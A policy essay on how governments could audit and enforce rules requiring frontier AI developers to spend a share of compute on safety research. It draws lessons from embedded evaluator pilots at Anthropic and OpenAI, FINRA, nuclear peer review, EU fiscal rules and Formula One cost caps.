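| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI selects which employees can talk freely |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not because it is unfavourable |

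Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR, but its other evaluators get less access. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

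OpenAI's programme is narrower. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

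In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Six weeks may be long enough to judge a set of tests, but a company could keep its compute records in order for that long and then return to its earlier practices.

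Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI told the team that a large "safety" project was preparation for the next training run. Without documents, the team could publish only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. A spending rule could let auditors take such reports straight to the regulator.

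None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has said it will let embedded evaluators verify its compute figures, but METR's lack of access to model architecture would make some of that work difficult. An experiment on a new architecture might make models easier to oversee, cheaper to run, or both, and an auditor who could not see the design would have to rely on the company to say which of these applied.

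Evaluators whom a company invites can still criticize it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review. These reviews do not show how many harsher critics the companies never invited.

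In its October assessment, which Anthropic says was separate from its embedded-evaluator pledge, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward because it was published while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the assessment's heavy redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, but he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. A regulator could avoid that problem by reading the full version in confidence.

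METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a better format for checking a spending rule. METR assessed several companies as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals. But each company again approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Who would choose and pay

Both pilots let the developer choose its evaluator. Payment arrangements vary. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that donations fund METR, but that companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. A company that withdrew could not reduce METR's income, but it could end the access METR's work depends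 on. Donations might also fall short if every frontier developer needed a permanent team.

Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should not own shares in the developer or depend on it. An audit fee may matter little to a firm as large as Accenture, but a partnership to sell Claude to Accenture's clients could be worth much more.

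Illinois already requires outside audits, and legislation could change who chooses the auditor. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own federally licensed verifier, much as factories in Gujarat hired their auditors under the old system. A verifier would risk its licence by filing a false report, but only if someone repeated enough of its work to catch it.

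ARI would start with government examiners alone and bring in private verifiers over two later phases. In the first of these, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk, to work alongside the government. In the second, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A marked difference between any two assessments would lead to a review. The government would also do some of the examinations itself, so it could compare its results with the verifiers' work.

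This last phase includes most of what worked in Gujarat, since developers would pay verifiers through a common fund and the government would inspect the verifiers' work. It also resembles the American system of rotating bank examiners, but with the advantage that two verifiers would check the same company at about the same time. The regulator would soon notice if the verifiers that developers chose kept giving better marks than the assigned ones.

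ARI would also rotate verifiers, restrict job moves between verifiers and developers, and cap the share of revenue that a verifier could earn from any one developer. The cap could not be very low, because if there are only five developers and a verifier does no other work, at least one developer must provide 20 percent or more of its revenue. A lower cap would push verifiers to find other business, and the most likely customers might be the developers themselves.

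### Industry bodies with a government behind them

Developers could also check each other. American nuclear operators have done this since 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island led them to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, the institute sends a team, including staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each site. The grades are confidential, but other operators' chief executives hear them, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

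Nuclear operators and AI developers both have a strong reason to care about each other's safety within their own industry, because one serious accident could turn the public against all of them. But most nuclear operators had local monopolies when they founded the institute, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training runs would give away its most valuable secrets.

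The institute also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that ran it changed little until the commission closed the plant in March 1987. The commission had learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, the institute pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

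The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes it as a model for AI. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the business. Brokers have to join, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

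The SEC has to approve FINRA's major rules and requires most FINRA directors to come from outside the industry. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency to supervise a similar body for frontier developers. Developers above some level of compute, revenue or research spending would have to join. The body would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include every major American developer except xAI. Thomas suggests its rules could include a minimum share of revenue to be spent on safety, which makes this one of the few proposals that would let developers jointly set a spending floor by law.

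Revenue would be an odd base for the floor, though it is easy to audit. A developer funded by investors that used nearly all its chips for training could have little revenue and owe almost nothing. One that mainly served customers would owe much more, even if it did far less frontier research.

Legal authority would also let the developers agree on safety standards without fear of a cartel case. That authority would worry some of their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, rejected Amodei's September proposals partly because he does not want "a small group of commercially aligned companies" to write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Thomas replies to such concerns that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment and government approval would be more open.

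Thomas expects about a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. For outsiders to have a majority, as they do at FINRA, the board would need at least 13 of them. Without that majority, the developers could set a floor that protected them from one another's accidents but ignored most of the harm to the public.

FINRA's record is mixed. It was supposed to oversee a brokerage run by the fraudster Bernie Madoff, and it set up an office for whistleblowers in response to the scandal. Mark Thomas, who presented the idea of a similar body for AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a body with a dozen AI developers as members could watch each one much more closely. But its strongest penalty would be harder to use. FINRA can ban one broker out of 3,000 and hardly anyone else will notice, while closing one of a dozen developers would cut off customers who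 had built their businesses on its models. When he presented the idea, Thomas acknowledged that many details of how to adapt and govern such a body were still open.

### Questions for judging an audit arrangement

A government or developer that proposes auditors for a safety floor or compute ceiling should be able to answer these questions.

1. **Would two competent auditors get the same answer?** If they often disagree about what counts as safety research, the definition needs work before anyone's independence matters much.
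2. **Can the company choose, refuse or replace the auditor?** A company that can only reject an auditor still has some influence, because auditors will know what happened to the last one.
3. **What else does the auditor get from the company?** This includes consulting work, free computing power, access for other research, and the chance of a job or a takeover.
4. **Who repeats part of the work, and how much of it?** The people who do so should choose the sample after the auditor has finished.
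5. **Can the auditor see records that nobody prepared for an audit?** Requests for chips and messages between researchers may reveal a project's purpose better than its official description.
6. **Can employees speak to the auditor without their managers finding out?** If not, the auditor will hear little about relabelling from the people who did it.
7. **Does a regulator see what the company removes from the public report?** Otherwise, the company can withhold the evidence behind an unwelcome finding from everyone who could act on it.
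8. **Who has to act on a bad report, and by when?** An auditor who finds a shortfall in March does little good if the developer can finish its training run before anyone has to respond.

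## Penalties, exceptions and revisions

Euro members share a currency and a central bank but set their own budgets, so heavy borrowing by one can harm the rest. The Stability and Growth Pact, which EU governments agreed in 1997, limits that borrowing. When a government breaks the limits, the finance ministers of the other governments, whose countries have the same limits, have to act. AI regulators can draw on more than 25 years of evidence from the pact on what happens when strong members break a rule.

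### The limits and how often governments kept them

The pact's best-known limits are a deficit of 3 percent of GDP and a public debt of 60 percent of GDP. Later reforms added others. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, which advises the European Commission, checks each country's figures against four limits and ignores the many exceptions that the law allows. The table simplifies the definitions in the board's *Compliance Tracker*.

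| | Until 2024 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | At most 3% of GDP, or 3.5% for a single year | Unchanged |
| Debt | At most 60% of GDP, or the excess falls by a twentieth a year | At most 60%, or debt falls by 1 point a year if above 90% and by 0.5 points if between 60% and 90% |
| Structural balance, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions | A target for each country, or an improvement of 0.5% of GDP a year | A deficit of at most 1.5%, or an improvement of 0.4 points a year (0.25 for countries with extra time) |
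| Growth of spending | No faster than the economy's long-run growth, minus a margin for countries that still have to cut their deficits | No faster than a limit set for each country |

From 1998 to 2021, governments met these limits in slightly more than half of all cases. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia met them in about two thirds of cases or more, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal met them in a third or less. Part of this difference arises because a country with little debt always meets the debt limit.

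High compliance can also be misleading. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 percent of EU countries met the deficit and debt limits, because a boom had raised their tax revenue. Far fewer met the two limits designed to discount the effects of a boom. An AI developer could likewise stay under a ceiling on known incidents for years while its models became more dangerous, so a regulator should not treat a clean record as proof that the ceiling is low enough.

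After 2011 the Commission counted a country as broadly compliant if it missed the structural or spending limit by no more than 0.5 percent of GDP. The average miss then settled at about 0.5 percent, apparently because governments treated the tolerance as part of the limit. A regulator that sets a safety floor of 10 percent of compute but overlooks shortfalls of one percentage point should expect some developers to settle at 9 percent.

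### Ministers who judge one another

In November 2003 the Commission wanted to step up proceedings against France and Germany, whose deficits were above 3 percent. The finance ministers refused, and in 2005 the EU made the pact more flexible. Ministers who voted for strict treatment had to consider that their own countries might need leniency later.

The EU tried to fix this in 2011 by making many penalties automatic unless a large majority of ministers voted against them. That gave the Commission much more control. But in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had failed to correct their deficits, the Commission itself recommended fines of zero. The ministers agreed, and no country has paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

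Two countries have paid fines for false statistics. Spain paid about €19 million over the accounts of the Valencia region, and Austria about €27 million over those of Salzburg. These fines were small, but they suggest that governments find it easier to punish a false report than a budget they might have passed themselves. An AI law could therefore start with firm penalties for false compute records, even if legislators still disagree about how heavily to penalize a shortfall in safety work.

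Mutual leniency is one explanation for the missing fines. Another is that a fine makes a deficit larger and is hard to defend in a recession. The rules also had some effect without fines. Compliance with the deficit limit improved from 2011 to 2013 despite a weak economy, when most EU countries were in a formal correction procedure or a rescue programme and investors were nervous. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites an estimate that countries in breach pay 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more in interest than countries in compliance. AI developers have no comparable lenders who lose money when safety work falls short, unless insurers or investors take on that role.

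The record shows a risk in any plan that puts developers on the board that punishes them. A company that expects to miss its own safety floor next year has a reason to be lenient with a rival this year. Giving the decision to someone else helps only if that person can upset the companies without serious consequences.

### A path for each country, and ways around it

In 2024 the EU replaced much of this system with a multi-year spending path for each country. Gordo's *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules* describes the aim as a more realistic framework that governments would regard as their own. The Commission now monitors one main figure, government spending after adjustments such as leaving out interest payments. According to the European Commission (2026), a control account for each country adds up how far spending has strayed above or below the path. If a government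 overspends by 0.2 percent of GDP this year and underspends by the same amount next year, its account returns to zero.

The change made some demands much lighter. By the secretariat's definitions, a country with debt of 140 percent of GDP used to have to cut it by about 4 points a year and now has to cut it by 1. A lighter requirement may still reduce debt more if governments meet it, but early signs are mixed. The EU IFIs Network, a group of independent national councils that check budgets, reported in early 2026 that just over a quarter of the councils thought their country was likely to respect its spending limit fully that year. Many expected compliance to depend on the tolerance in the control accounts.

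These councils can make a breach embarrassing but cannot punish it. Countries that set one up before 2011 have compliance scores about 20 percentage points higher than those that did so later. It is unclear how much of that difference the councils caused, since a country that already cares about its debt is more likely to create one.

Exceptions have also grown. The EU suspended the normal limits for every country from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. It later let each country exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year for defence. In June 2025 the European Fiscal Board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, warned that this must not become "a back door for broader fiscal loosening", as Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area* reports. A year later the Commission offered to extend the exception to some energy spending,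 according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. The European Fiscal Board (2026) responded that energy measures did not justify looser budgets.

Each exception had a serious reason. The defence clause followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the energy clause followed a war in the Middle East. But adding a purpose to an existing exception is easier than winning support for a new exception. If a rule on AI compute exempted work for national defence, people would probably ask to exempt cybersecurity next, and then medicine.

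### The best rule when penalties are weak

Halac and Yared's earlier work on joint fiscal rules assumed that governments obey their limits. In their 2022 paper, a government can borrow as much as it likes, and society can only threaten it with a penalty of limited size.

Suppose that a government held to a deficit *x* points below the one it wants suffers a loss of *x*², and that the largest possible penalty is 4 in the same units. The government will then accept a deficit at most 2 points below the one it wants. Under a limit of 3 percent, a government that wants a deficit of 4.5 percent will comply, and one that wants 6 percent will break the limit and take the penalty.

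If the largest penalty rises to 9, governments will accept a limit up to 3 points below what they want. Society can then tighten the limit to 2.5 percent, and governments will break it only if they want more than 5.5 percent, rather than 5. Halac and Yared prove more generally that harsher penalties allow a tighter limit and lead to fewer breaches. A government that hires better auditors for its AI rules should therefore raise the safety floor at the same time.

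A rule can be well designed even if governments sometimes break it. When penalties are weak, a limit loose enough for every government to respect may do very little in ordinary years. If extreme needs are rare, society is better off with a tighter limit, even though a government will break it in an emergency and be penalized. The looser limit is better if extreme needs are common, because a tighter one would mean punishing governments all the time.

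In the model, the best penalty is either zero or the largest one available. Penalties there hurt society as well as the government, so a medium one does harm while deterring fewer governments than the maximum would. Halac and Yared note that graduated penalties are better if they hurt only the government. A fine on an AI developer moves money from shareholders to the treasury and does society little harm, so it can rise with the size of the breach. Shutting down a popular AI model also hurts its customers, so a regulator should reserve shutdowns for serious breaches and make clear in advance that such breaches will lead to one.

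Some rules have no outside enforcer. In Halac and Yared's working-paper version, the penalty for breaking such a rule is a period of overspending. Something similar happened in Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next government kept ignoring it. An agreement that developers enforce among themselves would have the same weakness, because their main threat against a cheat is to start racing again, and much of the harm from that would fall on the public.

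### Why a strict rule can backfire

Halac and Yared assume that society will carry out its threat. Dovis and Kirpalani (2020), in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*, study a central government that may not carry out its own. Local governments borrow too much because they expect the central government to rescue them, but they are unsure whether it is tough or soft. Dovis and Kirpalani find that a fiscal rule reduces borrowing if the central government has a good reputation for toughness, and increases borrowing if its reputation is poor.

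A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a rule can increase borrowing. A state is considering a wasteful loan that would bring it 20 in benefits. It will have to repay 100 if the central government is tough and nothing if it is soft. If the state thinks both are equally likely, it expects to repay 50 on average, so it does not borrow.

Now the central government introduces a borrowing limit with a penalty of 5 for a small breach. The state can test the government by breaking the limit slightly. There is a 50 percent chance that the government will impose the penalty, so the expected penalty is 2.5. There is also a 50 percent chance that it will let the breach pass, in which case the state learns that the government is soft and takes the loan, for a gain of 20. The expected gain of 10 exceeds the expected penalty of 2.5, so the state breaks the limit. Without the limit, the state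 could not have tested the government while risking only a small penalty.

If the state is 90 percent sure that the central government is tough, it would lose 4.5 by testing it and gain only 2, so the state obeys. In this example, the rule works when the state is more than 80 percent sure. Between 20 and 80 percent, the rule makes matters worse.

In Dovis and Kirpalani's model, even a central government with a poor reputation can adopt binding rules, because its choice of rule signals whether it is likely to enforce them. Since governments with weak resolve also adopt strict rules, a tough-sounding AI law is weak evidence that a government will punish its most valuable developer. Companies will learn much more from how it responds to the first breach. A government that doubts its own resolve would do better to start with a 5 percent floor and punish the first shortfall than to announce 25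 percent and then grant a waiver. Developers' own promises work similarly. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, outsiders had less reason to rely on its remaining commitments.

### Formula One's limits on money and compute

Formula One teams spend heavily on research to beat one another by tiny margins. In 2021 the sport's governing body, the FIA, introduced a common cost cap with a base of $145 million per team for the year. The cap excludes some large expenses, such as drivers' pay and marketing.

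The FIA also limits how much each team can test the shape of its car in wind tunnels and computer simulations. For simulations it limits computing power, which it calculates from the number of processor cores, their clock speed and the running time. Teams that place higher in the championship get smaller allowances. Since 2022 the top team has received 70 percent of the standard amount, and each place below it adds 5 percentage points, up to 115 percent for the tenth team. With a standard allowance of 320 wind-tunnel runs over about two months, the top team gets 224 and the tenth team gets 368.

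In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded its 2021 cap by £1.86 million, or 1.6 percent. Most of the excess came from a tax credit that the team had handled wrongly. Without that error, the excess would have been about 0.4 percent. Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10 percent cut in its testing allowance for a year. As the leading team, it had 70 percent of the standard allowance, and the cut reduced this to 63 percent, or from 224 wind-tunnel runs to about 202.

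The fine was roughly three times the overspend, which would deter a breach if the chance of getting caught was above a third and each extra pound was worth only a pound to the team. An extra pound can be worth more than that, because a small improvement in a car can decide a championship. Red Bull's driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 title, and the team won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, even though the testing cut applied for most of them. Nobody can say how the team would have done without the cut, but rivals had reason to think the penalty too light. The penalty also came ten months after the season ended, which would be much too late for an AI training run.

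The FIA punished the strongest team in its sport, something the EU's finance ministers have never done to a comparably powerful member state. The FIA does not race, so it has no breach of its own to excuse. A punished team's rivals gain places and prize money, so they press for enforcement, whereas a finance minister gains little from a fine on Spain. A team that rejects the rules has no comparable championship to join, and hardly anyone outside the sport suffers if one car gets slower.

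Governments have a harder job with AI than the FIA has with racing teams, because they may rely on a developer for defence work, tax revenue and economic growth, and the developer can threaten to move some of its work abroad. Even the FIA might hesitate to expel a famous team that draws large audiences. But a government could copy two of the FIA's advantages by giving the decision to a body that neither builds nor buys frontier models, and by letting rival developers submit evidence of a breach and appeal against a lenient ruling. The body would have to check rivals' complaints carefully, since a rival would also gain from a false one.

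The sliding scale is a poorer model. Formula One gives the leading teams smaller allowances so that the others can catch up and the racing stays close. In AI, close competition between developers is the main danger. If capability research were normally capped at 10 percent of compute, the same scale would allow the leading developer 7 percent and the tenth 11.5 percent. The leader would then have less time for safety work before its rivals caught up. A regulator that wanted to restrain the leader could instead lower the cap for everyone.

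### Working out a fine

A fine deters a breach if the developer expects to lose more than it gains. Take a developer that spends $20 billion a year on compute and has to use 10 percent of it for safety research. It uses only 6 percent and moves the remaining $800 million of compute to capability research, which makes it $1 billion better off. If *G* is the gain, *q* the chance that auditors catch the breach, and *F* the fine, the developer will comply if

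*q* × *F* > *G*.

With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $4 billion.

Auditors will also make mistakes, because they have to judge what counts as safety research. If they wrongly accuse compliant developers with probability *f*, breaking the rule raises a developer's chance of being fined by only *q* − *f*. The fine therefore has to exceed *G*/(*q* − *f*) to deter violations. The table uses a gain (*G*) of $1 billion.

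| Chance of catching a breach | Minimum fine, no false accusations | Minimum fine, 4% false accusations | Expected yearly cost to a compliant developer, 4% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.25 billion | $1.3 billion | $53 million |
| 50% | $2 billion | $2.2 billion | $87 million |
| 25% | $4 billion | $4.8 billion | $190 million |
| 5% | $20 billion | $100 billion | $4 billion |

The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, if the penalties are sufficiently harsh. But the last row shows that if whistleblowers expose few breaches and auditors sometimes make mistakes, the fine becomes so large that no court would impose it and no company could pay it, so the rule can work only if detection improves.

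Existing maximum fines may also be too low. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the EU AI Act's limit of 3 percent of turnover is $1.2 billion, slightly less than the fine needed even in the first row of the table.

The fine should rise with the shortfall. Under a flat $4 billion fine, a developer that has decided to cheat by one point might as well cheat by all ten. A fine of $1 billion for each missing point would deter a 4-point shortfall equally well and give the developer a reason to keep any shortfall small.

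The regulator will not know the gain exactly. The market price of the diverted chips provides a starting point, but the developer may value the lead over its rivals at much more. The regulator could reduce the guesswork by taking away the gain, barring the developer from selling or using any model trained with the diverted compute until it had made up the missing safety work. If that removed the whole gain whenever auditors caught the breach, the necessary fine would fall to *G* × (1 − *q*)/*q*. At 80 percent detection that is $250 million instead of $1.25 billion, and at 25 percent it is $3 billion instead of $4 billion.

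### Taking compute instead of money

During a chip shortage, taking chips from a developer can be a more effective penalty than a fine, because a rich investor can pay the fine but can't easily replace the chips. When the Formula One team Red Bull was fined and had its testing cut, the cut had the same advantage over the fine, because the team could not legally buy back the lost testing.

The obvious penalty is to make a developer return the missing compute to safety research, with interest. The regulator should state the debt as a share of the developer's compute. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips falls 4 percentage points short for six months, depriving its safety team of 4,000 chips, and auditors find out a year later. If the developer's compute doubles every six months, it has 400,000 chips by then. Returning 4,000 chips for six months would take only 1 percent of its compute, while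 returning 4 percent would take 16,000 chips. If auditors catch half of all such breaches, the debt has to double to deter them, to 8 percent or 32,000 chips.

Those chips should come from capability research, since customers did nothing wrong, though it may not be possible to take them all at once. Under the AI Futures Project's example shares, only 5 percent of compute would be left for capability research, so a debt of 8 percentage points for six months would use up all of it for almost ten months. This would in effect pause the developer's capability research, a severe penalty, but one that would harm the public less than switching off the developer's products.

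The developer could also fill its extra safety quota with useless experiments. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to give the chips to outside safety researchers, who would have strong reason to use them well.

### An escape clause for a rival's progress

The AI Futures Project would let American developers speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A law would need a test for when that condition is met, and the simplest is the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models.

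If officials need one month to confirm a rival's progress and another to decide, and developers need two months to restart training, the exception has to take effect while the lead is still more than four months. Allowing two more months for measurement error would raise the threshold to six months. But the AI Futures Project estimates the current lead at only about four to eight months, so developers might qualify for the exception on the day the rule began. The better measure is how long China would need to catch up if American developers stopped, which the group estimates at about a year. Outsiders would find this estimate much harder to check than a gap in test scores.

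Developers should not be able to invoke the clause themselves, because they would gain from it and know better than anyone how to make a rival look threatening. An intelligence agency may see more of the rival's progress but may also prefer a false alarm to a missed threat. An independent panel with access to secret information could certify that the test has been met, and the head of government could then decide whether to act on it. The exception would end after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it. The panel would have the same role as Europe's fiscal councils, but unlike them it could stop the government from using the exception.

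The exception should lift only the ceiling on capability research and keep the safety floor. In Gan's scenario, the foreign follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, so when the leader speeds up, the follower does too. Dropping the safety floor as well would make both countries' models more dangerous and might add very little to the lead.

Halac and Yared point out that under some escape clauses, such as Switzerland's, using the exception brings costly measures later. A developer that used more than its normal share for capability research could likewise owe extra safety work afterwards. It would then have less reason to ask for the exception when the threat was doubtful.

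International agreements usually let a country leave. Finke notes that several arms treaties allow withdrawal after "extraordinary events", which each country judges for itself. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on these grounds in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not accept that it has left. For an AI agreement, Finke proposes a notice period of four months, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. If every capable country joined, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

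### Carrying unused compute forward

A developer may not need its full allowance for capability research every month. If the unused part expires, the developer will run pointless experiments at the end of each month to use it up. Letting the developer save the unused part avoids this, but allows a surge of capability research later.

A developer with a 10 percent ceiling on capability research might have 100,000 chips in the first half of the year and 200,000 in the second. If it does no capability research in the first half, it saves the use of 10,000 chips for six months. If it then uses all of that in a single month of the second half, it can add 60,000 chips to its normal 20,000, which puts 40 percent of its compute into capability research that month. If the rule lets it save percentage points instead of chip-hours, six months at 10 points gives it 60 extra points, so it can use 70 percent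 of its compute, or 140,000 chips.

A developer would most want such a surge for a large training run, when the ceiling also matters most. The regulator could count savings in chip-hours, let them expire after three months, and cap the total in any month at, for example, 12 percent.

Carrying forward extra safety work is less of a problem. If a developer exceeds its safety floor in January and falls below it in June, the early research still helps with later models. Falling short first is more dangerous, because the developer might finish a new model before it makes up the shortfall. Europe's control accounts allow a country to overspend first and compensate later. An AI rule could give credit for early safety work without letting developers borrow against future work.

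A surge can also happen without any formal savings, for instance when companies use training data they prepared during a pause. A long international agreement would leave a large stock of chips that nobody was using for capability research, and development could become extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for such an agreement, though it thinks a national rule needs this less. A regulator can reduce the surge at the end of a national rule by raising the ceiling in small steps over a year or more, instead of all at once on a known date.

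### When to change the number

Any number in an AI rule will soon be out of date, so the law should say when and how it changes. Finke would end the first phase of an international agreement after five years, with a possible two-year extension. He considers a fixed date a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, but countries would find it harder to agree on whether it had happened.

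Five years is too long for a national rule to go without review if a takeoff could last 18 months. A yearly review might be reasonable, with a formula that adjusts the compute ceiling between reviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 7.6 × 10²³ after three months and 3.3 × 10²³ after a year to hold capability steady. Without the formula, each missed review would let developers build more capable systems under the same ceiling.

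Reviews also give companies a chance to weaken the rule. The EU relaxed its fiscal pact in 2005, soon after the euro area's two largest economies had broken it. Governments can also renegotiate their own spending paths. The Netherlands submitted a new spending plan after an election, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026). The European Fiscal Board sees early signs that some countries are raising their spending paths when growth turns out better than expected. A developer should not be able to renegotiate its safety share because it has a new chief executive or a good year. The regulator could limit reviews to evidence it specified beforehand, such as measured capabilities, audit errors, and how much useful work safety teams did with their chips.

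When a rule is revised, the old number should stay in force, with auditors in place, until the new one begins. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports that the Commission paid less attention to budgets during the switch to the new European system in 2024, although the old rules still applied. A few months without enforcement would matter far more in AI, because a developer could use them for a large training run. Keeping the old number in force will give anyone who prefers it a reason to delay the review, but developers will still have a limit during the delay.
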